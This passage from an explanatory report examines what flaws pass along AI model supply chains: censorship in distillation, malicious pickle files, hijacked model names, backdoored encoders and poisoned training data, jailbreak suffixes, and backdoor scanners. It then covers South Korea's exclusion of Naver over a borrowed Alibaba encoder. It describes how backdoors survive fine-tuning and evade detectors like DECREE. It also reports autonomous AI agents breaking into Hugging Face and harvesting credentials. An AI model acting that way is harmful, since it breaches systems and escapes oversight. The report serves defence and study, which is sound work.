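These experiments raise the question of whether a model that learns finance from a Chinese model could also acquire its political censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) collected a large set of prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and other models did not. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported that its finance model hadn't inherited censorship from a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash.

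*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), describes the test. The student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's answers were 45.45 points more evasive about China than about the comparison topics.

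*AI Model Distillation Safety*, a review by the security company Penligent, gives the corresponding gap for GPT-OSS as 0.43 points before training and −1.39 after training with DeepSeek as the teacher. This 1.82-point change doesn't fit Gorlla's statement that every student stayed within 1 point of its base, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion, because the change was away from DeepSeek's behaviour.

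The experiment gave censorship very little opportunity to transfer. Teacher and student started from different weights, and the finance data contained nothing politically sensitive about China. Some readers of Gorlla's post objected that this made the result obvious, while others replied that the experiment was meant to test transfer through unrelated data. The replies have a point, but CTGT's training method is a bigger limitation. According to Penligent, DeepSeek wrote only a short hint at the first mistake in each of the student's solutions. The student then continued in its own words, and CTGT trained it on about the next 100 tokens. In the owl experiment, the student trained on 10,000 complete replies from its teacher. Semafor's description of CTGT using DeepSeek's "outputs as training data" therefore suggests more exposure than the student had.

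CTGT also has a commercial interest. It sells distilled models to regulated industries, and Gorlla told Semafor that financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases partly because they fear inherited censorship. Evidence that this fear is unfounded could enlarge CTGT's market, although Semafor reports that the models it currently sells don't use Chinese ones. CTGT has published its prompts and code, so others can repeat the evaluation.

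The result is good evidence that this finance model didn't acquire this kind of censorship. A buyer can infer much less from it about a model trained on a Chinese teacher's complete answers, or one that shares its teacher's starting weights. Gorlla says CTGT will next try a Chinese teacher with a student built on Alibaba's Qwen. That would be a close test of subliminal learning only if the teacher came from the same Qwen base, since two Chinese models can have different starting weights.

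## Which security flaws pass to the models built on a component?

Most inherited flaws are harder to spot than censorship, which anyone can notice by asking a model about Chinese politics. Suppose a security team hears that something is wrong with Heron, the base of Vesper. Heron's file might contain a program that attacks whoever opens it, or its weights might contain a backdoor. Heron might be easy to fool, as most neural networks are, without anyone having planned it. Or its makers might have trained it, deliberately or by accident, to behave in a way the clinics don't want. The team needs to know which flaw it has, because fine-tuning affects each one differently.

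### Files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious file may therefore run an attacker's program before the model is used. The newer safetensors format stores only a short description of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. According to Hive Security, a small security blog, the format is designed so that it can't execute code. The training library PyTorch also has a setting that accepts only weights from a pickle file, but a bug in versions up to 2.5.1 could let code run anyway.

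File scanners look for suspicious function calls in pickle files but sometimes miss them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner hadn't flagged.

This kind of attack doesn't pass through the weights. If the firm behind Vesper had loaded a copy of Heron containing malicious code, fine-tuned it and saved the result as safetensors, the code wouldn't be in Heron-Clinic's file. But the code would already have run on the firm's machine, where it could have stolen passwords or altered the next model the firm saved.

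A model can also come with code that defines its architecture, and models built on it usually keep that code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) considers an attacker who hides behaviour in that code or in the computation graph, which is the sequence of operations a model performs. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally not the graph. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that such a backdoor can survive even retraining from scratch. Comparing weights wouldn't reveal it, so somebody has to read the code.

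### Abandoned names

An attacker can also replace the whole model. Hugging Face identifies a model by the owner's name and the model's name. When an owner deletes its account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model under the same full name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows the possible consequences.

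Researchers found models that Google's Vertex AI service still listed as verified although their owners had left Hugging Face. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they got into the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers then removed the malicious code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

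If an owner deletes its account, programs that use its models stop working, and somebody will probably investigate. Transferring a model to another company is more dangerous, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs keep working. If the original owner later deletes its account and an attacker registers its old account name, the redirect stops and programs download the attacker's model without interruption.

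Google began checking daily for abandoned models after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers specify the exact version of a model by its commit, an identifier tied to the repository's contents. A program that requests the old commit should fail if an impostor has taken over the name. Developers can also keep their own copy of a model, or check that its signature comes from the publisher they expect.

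Reused names also make lineage records less reliable. If two models have had the same name, a bill of materials that gives only a parent's name could refer to either one. A team that fine-tuned the impostor would have inherited all its weights, and might find no trace of the original when comparing its own model's weights with the original's.

### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

Someone who broke into Hugging Face's own systems might not need to take over any names. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses to run code on a machine that processes datasets. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

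Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It also checked its software packages and container images and found them clean. It was still investigating whether the agents had reached customer data. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a later account on a personal blog, Dubach adds that the company found no unauthorised commits, but cautions that this doesn't prove the agents were unable to write to its systems.

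There is no reported case of an altered model from this breach. However, the company's statement covers only public models and is based on its own investigation. Anyone who recorded a model's hash before July can check that model independently by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

### Backdoors in a shared encoder

A backdoor in the weights can't harm the computer that loads them, but it can pass to every model that uses them. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) demonstrated this with image encoders. In general terms, a poisoned encoder E′ treats an ordinary image x almost as the clean encoder E would, but a trigger t makes it produce nearly the same vector v* whatever else the image contains:

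E′(x) ≈ E(x), but E′(x with t) ≈ v*.

Suppose one customer trains a classifier C₁ to recognise road signs and another trains C₂ to sort medical scans. When an image contains the trigger, C₁ outputs roughly C₁(v*) and C₂ roughly C₂(v*), regardless of the sign or scan. Neither customer did anything wrong in training, and both classifiers work normally on images without the trigger. Jia and colleagues reported high attack success rates with little loss of accuracy, including on public encoders from Google and OpenAI.

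*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) extended the idea to models that describe images in words. Liu and Zhang poisoned the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models whose makers had left the encoders frozen. The trigger was faint noise, and the attack counted as successful if the model's caption described the main subject of a picture the attacker had chosen, such as a cat, instead of the picture it was given. The table gives the range of success rates across five image collections.

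| Method | LLaVA-1.5, with a CLIP encoder | MiniGPT-4, with an EVA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang's poisoned encoder | 100% | 98–99% |
| BadEncoder, adapted to this task | 0–4% | 99–100% |
| Clean encoder, with noise designed to fool it | 10–53% | 0–3% |

The poisoned encoder reduced LLaVA's scores on ordinary images by only 1.4 points on average, so routine testing would probably miss it. It also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further poisoning. BadEncoder's failure on LLaVA is not very reassuring, because its adapted version damaged the encoder so badly that LLaVA performed poorly even without a trigger. Liu and Zhang may also have tuned this rival method less carefully than their own.

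While the encoder stays frozen, fine-tuning the language model doesn't change the poisoned vectors. These results don't establish what happens when a developer trains the encoder further, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

If the fine-tuning examples never contain the trigger, fine-tuning does not directly correct the model's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if training on these clean examples happens to change weights it depends on.

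Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in models that control robots. They planted backdoors triggered by an ordinary object in one such model, OpenVLA-7B, fine-tuned it on clean data, and tested it on four sets of simulated tasks. After fine-tuning, the average success rates of three earlier types of backdoor fell to 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7%, but the rate for one designed to persist was still 95.3%.

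The difference depended largely on where the backdoor was. Fine-tuning changed the image encoder, projector and language model 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed sensitive parts such as the one that produces the robot's movements. Developers often borrow the parts that changed least, so fine-tuning on clean examples may do little to repair a borrowed component.

The experiment counted an attack as successful if the trigger stopped the robot from completing its task, which doesn't establish that the robot did what the attacker wanted. On one set of tasks, the model with the persistent backdoor completed the task 95.6% of the time without the trigger object and 2.0% with it. A clean model completed the task 96.9% of the time without the object and 96.2% with it, so the object alone didn't cause the failures. On a real robot arm, the attack succeeded 79.8% of the time on average.

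Language models can also keep a backdoor after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a base model without the backdoor, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

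### Poisoned documents

A base model may contain a backdoor that its maker does not know about. Developers collect training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents intended to teach a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes.

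The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that associated a trigger with gibberish into the text, and trained each combination with three random seeds, making 72 models.

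The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, e^L, where L is the average error per token. Perplexity is much higher for gibberish than for coherent text, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A larger training set therefore offers much less protection than it would if attackers needed a fixed percentage, at least for this behaviour and up to this model size.

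The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their proportion, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results don't show that the backdoor would reach customers. Developers train a base model much further before releasing it as a chatbot, and the study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive that stage. In a separate experiment with Pythia, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean data, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive.

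Tracing lineage can also miss backdoors that come from poisoned documents. If two companies separately collect the same poisoned web pages, their models could acquire the same backdoor without sharing any weights, and Cisco's definition of descent would treat the models as unrelated. A team that found such a backdoor in Heron should therefore look for models trained on the same data as well as for Heron's derivatives.

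### Weaknesses nobody planted

Neural networks also make mistakes that an attacker can exploit without changing the model. An adversarial input is an image or text altered, often slightly, to cause a particular mistake. If a product uses a public encoder, an attacker can design such an input on their own copy of the encoder and try it on the product.

Liu and Zhang test this in the last row of their results. For each clean encoder, they designed one pattern of faint noise and added it to every image. On average, 25% of LLaVA's captions then described the attacker's chosen subject, but only 2% of MiniGPT-4's did. Liu and Zhang call this attack ineffective because LLaVA's scores on general tests stayed stable. It is ineffective compared with a backdoor that works every time, but a security team would still care about one caption in four. The study doesn't report how often captions of unaltered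 images already described the same subject, which would have been a useful control.

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang and colleagues attacked image classifiers built on public models. They used the public model to design the attack inputs and never saw the classifier's weights. They also found ways to work out which public model a classifier came from. Tests that trace a model to its base can therefore help attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can use them to find out which public weights to design an attack with.

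Some adversarial inputs work across models that don't share weights. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) designed text that, when added to harmful requests, made Vicuna and similar open models answer them, then tried it on commercial chatbots. With several attempts allowed per request, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 1.8% without the added text. The corresponding rates were 46.9% and 8.0% for GPT-4, and 2.1% and zero for Claude 2. All these chatbots are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

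Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked especially well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. This is plausible, but the attack also succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, which had no such connection to Vicuna. An adversarial input that works on two models is a reason to check whether they are related, but it isn't good evidence that they are.

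Fine-tuning shifts the boundaries between a model's answers, so some inputs designed to attack the base model will stop working on a derivative. But fine-tuning doesn't remove the general weakness unless the developer trains specifically against it. Fixing the base model doesn't protect existing derivatives, because they contain older copies of its weights. Each developer has to apply the fix to their own model or rebuild on the new version.

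### Unwanted behaviour without a trigger

Prejudice, political evasiveness and a tendency to give wrong answers confidently can also come from the base model. These behaviours appear in normal use, so a buyer can test for them without knowing a secret trigger. Developers can also correct them more easily than a backdoor, because they can fine-tune on examples of the behaviour they want. A student model can pick up similar traits from a teacher model's outputs, although CTGT's finance model didn't acquire DeepSeek's censorship.

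Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that a developer wanted to keep. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary, harmless instructions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16%. Semafor makes a similar point about Chinese models, arguing that if developers can easily remove censorship, they can remove other restrictions just as easily. A safety report on Heron therefore can't replace a test of Vesper, even if Heron has no hidden flaws.

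### What backdoor scanners can find

A backdoor scanner has to look for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. For image encoders, the detector DECREE searches for the smallest change to the images that makes the encoder produce nearly the same vector for many different ones. This change is usually large for a clean encoder but may be small for a poisoned one, because a poisoned encoder already maps the trigger to one vector. DECREE divides the size of this change by the largest possible change and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

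Liu and Zhang tested the backdoor scanner DECREE on CLIP and EVA encoders. It flagged both encoders that carried the older BadEncoder backdoor but missed both that carried Liu and Zhang's own, which scored 0.220 and 0.498. A high detection rate on older backdoors may therefore not apply to a newer one. Two misses out of four isn't an estimate of how often DECREE fails in general, because Liu and Zhang designed their attack to avoid this kind of detection. Some other well-known scanners need a list of the classes a model can choose between, which an encoder on its own doesn't have.

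Another approach is to monitor a language model while it runs. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that a simple classifier could detect when a backdoor was about to act from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The classifier scored a triggered response as more suspicious than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself, and natural or better-hidden ones may leave different traces. This kind of monitor also can't show before deployment that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger.

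### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better scanners can't solve the whole problem. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test D can tell the clean model f from the altered model f̃ with more than a negligible advantage:

|Pr[D accepts f] − Pr[D accepts f̃]| ≤ ε(n).

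Here n is a security setting, such as the length of a cryptographic key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of n.

Their first result covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless part of the input contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a difference. With 128-bit security, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of succeeding. Somebody who could read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

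Their second result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the resulting weights look like those from a run without tampering. This proof needs a stronger assumption, that a certain problem about noisy data is hard. It applies to a simple type of network that learns from randomly chosen features, not to large language models trained in the usual way.

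The theorem is about what a skilled attacker can achieve in principle. Ordinary backdoors can be much easier to find, as BadEncoder was. The theorem also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) describes ways to do that for some restricted kinds of function. But no scanner can certify that an arbitrary model is free of backdoors, even when it finds none.

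### Fears about Chinese models

American officials fear that Chinese open models contain backdoors that could extract information from their users. Semafor reported in July 2026 that nobody had established this with solid evidence. That doesn't prove the models are safe, because scanners can miss backdoors. But the fear currently rests on what an attacker could do, which is equally true of models from any country. Weights can't send data anywhere on their own. The software around them would have to give the model access to private information and a way to send it out, so a company can reduce the risk by restricting that access.

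Suspicious behaviour can be hard to interpret. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code about 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. That resembles a trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely to be an accidental effect of political training than a deliberate backdoor. A buyer would want to avoid the vulnerable code in either case, although only a deliberate backdoor would support the officials' claim.

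### Choosing which models to test

Knowing a model's descent is most useful once somebody has found a flaw. Cisco argues that if an upstream model has a backdoor, companies will need to know which downstream models to review, and that a list organised by publisher could miss some of them. It also describes a fingerprint match as a reason for further inquiry, not automatic proof of risk.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this helps. Suppose a scanner catches a share s of backdoored models and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones. If a share π of the models tested have a backdoor, the probability that a flagged model really has one is

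sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one model in 10,000 on a public site has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the models the scanner flags there will have one. If a team instead scans only derivatives of a model known to be poisoned, and half of them have kept the backdoor, about 99% of the flagged models will have it.

A clean scan is less reassuring in that second group, because about 9% of the derivatives that pass will still have the backdoor. If the team knows the trigger, it should also test those derivatives with it. If Heron is the poisoned model, Vesper belongs on the list even though its publisher never mentioned Heron. The team can find out whether the flaw survived only by testing Vesper itself.

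## When does a borrowed component create dependence?

A component can have no hidden flaws and still leave its users dependent on its maker. In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry had to decide whether Naver's use of an Alibaba image encoder created such dependence, and it removed Naver from a national AI project because of the encoder. Naver said it could replace the encoder at any time, and at least one professor thought the ministry was applying the wrong test.

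### How Naver lost its place

The ministry wanted Korean models that reached 95% of the performance of the world's best. It gave the chosen teams graphics chips, data and money for engineers, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* describes the motive as fear that an American or Chinese company might suddenly raise its prices or withdraw permission to use its models.

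The call for proposals was for a model that a Korean team had designed and pretrained itself, not one made by fine-tuning an overseas model. The model also had to be free of problems with other companies' licences. When the ministry chose five teams in August 2025, it praised them all for starting from scratch. But people in the industry told AJP that the guidelines didn't expressly forbid external components.

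Naver (2025) announced two models on 29 December as its first results for the project. HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think takes in text and images and writes text, and the smaller 8B Omni can also take in and produce sound. Within about a week, developers compared 32B Think's image encoder with Alibaba's. Lee (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*. The Asia Business Daily reports that the Pearson correlation was also high, unlike in the false alarm over Upstage's Solar.

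Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder. On 15 January the ministry announced that Naver had been eliminated, although the company had passed the benchmark tests, according to Digital Today. Jie reported for The Investor that benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. The ministry withheld the teams' scores, so outsiders can't tell how Naver would have ranked with an acceptable encoder.

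### Which encoders Naver used

Several Korean reports say the image encoder came from "Qwen 2.4", but Alibaba went straight from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Naver's report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, names Qwen2.5-VL as the source of the design. *hyperclovax vision v2*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program that runs the model, also describes a Qwen2.5 encoder. Together with Naver's admission about the weights, these sources leave little doubt that the version was Qwen2.5.

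AJP and Jie name the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL, but Naver's report doesn't give a size. The size matters for the licence. AJP reports that Alibaba released the 32B version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whereas companies with more than 100 million monthly users have to ask Alibaba for a licence to use the 72B version.

The ministry also objected to an audio encoder. The two models are easy to confuse on this point, but 32B Think doesn't have an audio encoder. Naver's official model card, *HyperCLOVAX SEED Think 32B*, lists text, images and video as inputs. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026) explains that, for spoken conversations, one separate module turns the user's speech into text and another reads the reply aloud.

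According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), Naver took the model's audio encoder from 2024 work by Chu and colleagues, who had started from OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3. Their encoder is almost certainly the one in Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which has the same first author, year and starting point. Naver kept the encoder frozen throughout training.

### Was the image encoder frozen?

At the ministry's briefing, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) gives in translation, vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that developers commonly use external encoders. The trouble in this case, he said, was that Naver had used the weights in a frozen state without updating them. That is right for the audio encoder in 8B Omni. But Naver writes in both technical reports that it left the image encoder unfrozen throughout training, so that it could adapt to Korean material. (The 8B report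 isn't quite consistent, since it also describes a first stage in which Naver froze the encoder and trained only the adapter.)

The published similarity gives some support to Naver's account. A frozen copy should score exactly 1 against its source. If further training changes the weights in directions unrelated to their original values, a cosine of c means that the change, relative to the size of the original weights, is

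√(1/c² − 1).

For c = 0.9951 this comes to about 0.10, so the weights would have changed by roughly 10%, which is a lot for a frozen encoder. The calculation isn't conclusive, because the developers may have compared Naver's encoder with one from a different size of Qwen2.5-VL, and the encoders could differ slightly between sizes.

The ministry gave two reasons that don't fit together well. If the problem was that Naver hadn't updated the weights, its Korean training of the image encoder should have counted in its favour. But the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* quotes a stricter condition from the ministry's written statement, that developers must initialise the weights and then train them as a minimum requirement for independence. Further training on Alibaba's weights could not satisfy that. Jie's article includes both complaints, that Naver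 had fine-tuned overseas models and that its encoder didn't allow updates.

The stricter condition is the only one that clearly disqualifies both encoders, so it is the better explanation of the ruling.

### How much of the model was borrowed

The image encoder probably made up a little under 2% of 32B Think's parameters, not the roughly 12% that the Asia Business Daily attributed to industry sources. Hugging Face's *HyperCLOVAX SEED Text Think 32B hf*, the model card for a version from which a developer removed the encoder, lists about 600 million parameters for the encoder and about 33 billion for the remaining language model.

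The 12% may come from Naver's hardware requirements, which list about 8 of the 68 gigabytes of graphics memory, or almost 12%, for the encoder. The encoder's 600 million weights need only 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so most of the 8 is presumably working space for processing images.

Naver told the ministry that the encoder was a small part of the model, but Ryu said the evaluation had already finished by then. The encoder's share of the parameters is also a poor guide to how much it matters, because everything the language model receives about a picture passes through those 600 million weights.

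Naver borrowed two components besides the encoders, and it describes both openly. 8B Omni turns images into discrete tokens using a frozen component that other researchers made by fine-tuning Google's SigLIP 2. For speech, it uses a tokenizer built into SenseVoice-Large, an Alibaba speech recogniser.

Naver also used a borrowed component, less visibly, to prepare the training data for 32B Think. To filter out the worst Korean documents, it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to score them for quality. On a public collection, the new scorer separated good documents from bad with 86.9% accuracy, up from 69.0% for Naver's previous one. Alibaba's weights therefore influenced which documents Naver's language model was trained on, although none of those weights are in the language model. The rule about initialised weights doesn't cover this use, and nobody raised it at the briefing.

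### Learning to build a model

The ministry's best argument was about skill. Ryu compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning experience, according to Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*. If South Korea wants engineers who can build every part of a modern model, they have to practise the difficult parts, and downloading a finished encoder doesn't teach anyone how to train one. The state was providing scarce graphics chips for that practice. This argument applies whether or not Alibaba could ever take the encoder back.

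The government wants to use these models in core national infrastructure. Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that models used there must not carry a risk of technological dependence. He found the ruling predictable but thought the government might need to define independence more concretely.

Naver replied that it already had the skill. It said that it owned comparable image technology, called VUClip, and had chosen Alibaba's encoder because it was proven and compatible with other software. Naver had also done the larger job itself, running the first stage of 32B Think's language training on 6 trillion tokens. In its view, an encoder is an "optic nerve" that carries signals to the brain. (The analogy is weak, because an encoder also filters what it passes on.)

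Naver was also the only one of the five teams to present a model that handled both images and sound. A text-only model doesn't need an image encoder, so the rule was harder for the most ambitious entry to meet.

Borrowing encoders is normal. According to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*, Naver called verified encoders the international industry standard. *VTCBench* (2025) notes that the encoder in Moonshot's Kimi-VL started from Google's SigLIP, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL started from SigLIP 2. Qwen3-VL would have failed the Korean rule if China's government had applied it.

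Naver told KBS World that it had disclosed its choice in a technical report, which is only partly true. For the image encoder, its reports mention Qwen's architecture but not that Naver copied the weights. The ministry said that Naver's report had explicitly described using existing weights for both encoders, but the report did so only for the audio encoder.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, disagreed with the ministry more fundamentally. He told Digital Today that "the rights relationship" was what mattered. He argued that a country need not insist on training a model from scratch if it has the right and the ability to modify the model and run it on its own. This is a sensible test of control, but it doesn't answer Ryu's argument about skill, because a firm can have complete control of an encoder it couldn't build.

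### When the rule became clear

Naver could reasonably complain about the timing. On 7 January, a week before the result, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. On 14 January, AJP reported that the ministry still would not say whether models had to be wholly from scratch. The next day, the ministry described training from initialised weights as the basic condition that industry and academia accepted.

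*Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (Financial News, 2026) reports that critics complained the ministry had evaluated the teams by different criteria from those it used to recruit them.

The complaint is stronger for components than for the general principle. Anyone who read the call would have known that the ministry wanted Korean pretraining. But the call contrasted domestic models with derivatives made by fine-tuning an overseas one, and its wording didn't clearly cover Naver's case, a foreign encoder attached to the company's own language model. The ministry could have settled this with one sentence in July. However, Ryu said that Naver never asked whether it could use an external encoder. Choi Byungho of Korea University thought that, on a strict reading, 32B Think was unlikely to qualify, and he blamed Naver's strategy rather than its ability for submitting a model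 that didn't fit the requirements.

Ryu promised more specific standards that would base scores on how much of the training a team had done itself. That seems better than a pass-or-fail rule that treats a 600-million-weight encoder and a copied language model alike. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry said it had agreed on the criteria for the second round with the four competing teams.

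Upstage, SK Telecom and LG passed that round in August. By then the ministry was reconsidering the project's structure because leading models elsewhere were advancing so quickly, as Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports.

Naver declined to compete again for the vacant place. But in September the government chose a consortium led by Naver for another project, building a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026)). Evidently the government still considered Naver an acceptable supplier of sensitive AI after the January ruling.

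### What Alibaba could take away

A country that worries about dependence presumably has some harm in mind. The possible harms are easier to assess one at a time, by asking what would happen to Naver if Alibaba became hostile.

Alibaba can't simply withdraw permission to use weights it has released under Apache 2.0, or change their licence. The Asia Business Daily raised both possibilities for Qwen. The licence's copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", provided that users keep the notices and mark the files they change. Alibaba could release its next encoder on worse terms, but Apache 2.0 would still apply to the existing one.

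Some downloadable models are less safe to borrow. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. If a product built on the model or a derivative has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, its maker must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. A company that size couldn't legally remove every trace of the original name, as Vesper's makers did. A borrower needs a record of the exact model, version and size it used, because another release from the same family may have different terms.

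Naver can keep using the encoder without any connection to Alibaba because it has its own copy, which Alibaba can't switch off or alter. Dependence on other suppliers, such as NVIDIA, could be a bigger problem. According to Naver's model card, running 32B Think requires four NVIDIA A100 chips, which South Korea would find much harder to replace than an image encoder.

Naver could train the encoder further, and says it did, but it can't repeat Alibaba's training from the beginning because it doesn't have Alibaba's data. If Naver found a fault it could fix only by removing documents from the original training set, it would have to build a different encoder.

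Replacing the encoder is easy in one sense, since a developer has already cut it out of 32B Think and published the language model alone. Making a new encoder work equally well is harder, because the language model has learned to read the old one's vectors. Suppose that the old encoder is E, the new one is E′, and a matrix A roughly converts the new vectors into the old:

E(x) ≈ A E′(x).

Naver's projector is a single linear layer. If P is its matrix, then

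P E(x) ≈ (PA) E′(x),

so a new projector with the weights PA would let the language model carry on unchanged. How well this works depends on how good the approximation is. If the old encoder distinguishes two Korean letters and the new one doesn't, no matrix can restore the difference. If the new encoder sees something that the old one missed, the language model will need further training to make use of it.

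Naver's claim that it could replace the encoder has held up fairly well. ZDNet Korea's *네이버, 중국 AI 모델 걷어낸다* (2026) reported in April that the company had finished its own encoder in early March, less than two months after the ruling. That speed suggests it already had much of the technology. But Naver hadn't decided whether to put the new encoder into the published 32B Think, so the replacement people had argued about in January remained untested.

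Alibaba has no obligation to release future versions of its encoder. If it stopped, Naver's copy would keep working but would gradually fall behind. Naver can train a replacement, but the small firm behind Vesper probably can't. The same downloaded file could therefore make that firm, but not Naver, dependent on Alibaba's release plans.

Naver can have an open licence and a local copy of Alibaba's encoder without knowing what Alibaba trained it on or whether it contains a backdoor. This is the best technical argument for the ministry's rule. Naver has since made a version of this argument itself, writing at the launch of its own encoders in June that public services, industry and defence need suppliers who can explain exactly what data and architecture went into a model.

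Training from random weights avoids flaws planted in inherited weights, but poisoned web pages in the training data could still put a backdoor in a wholly Korean model.

### Models that stay on their maker's servers

When customers can reach a model only through an API, the provider controls nearly everything that Naver controlled. It can raise the price, change the terms, replace the model without notice or close a customer's account. The customer has no copy to fall back on and cannot inspect the weights. Depending on the contract, the provider may also keep a record of what the customer sends. This arrangement is much closer to the danger the government had in mind when it started the project.

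Bizhankook reports that SK Telecom uses models from other developers, such as the American company Anthropic, alongside its own in its services, and presents this as a strength of its bid. The ministry didn't break its own rule by letting SK Telecom through, because it was judging only the model the company had submitted. But Anthropic could end SK Telecom's use of its models, while Alibaba couldn't end Naver's use of the encoder. If the aim is to keep services running during a dispute with a foreign supplier, the ministry's rule excluded the safer arrangement.

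One advantage of an API is that a customer who has built little around it can switch to a competitor quickly. A company that has spent months fine-tuning a downloaded model may have to repeat that work if it changes models, so its dependence comes more from that work than from the licence.

### Reliance on a few families

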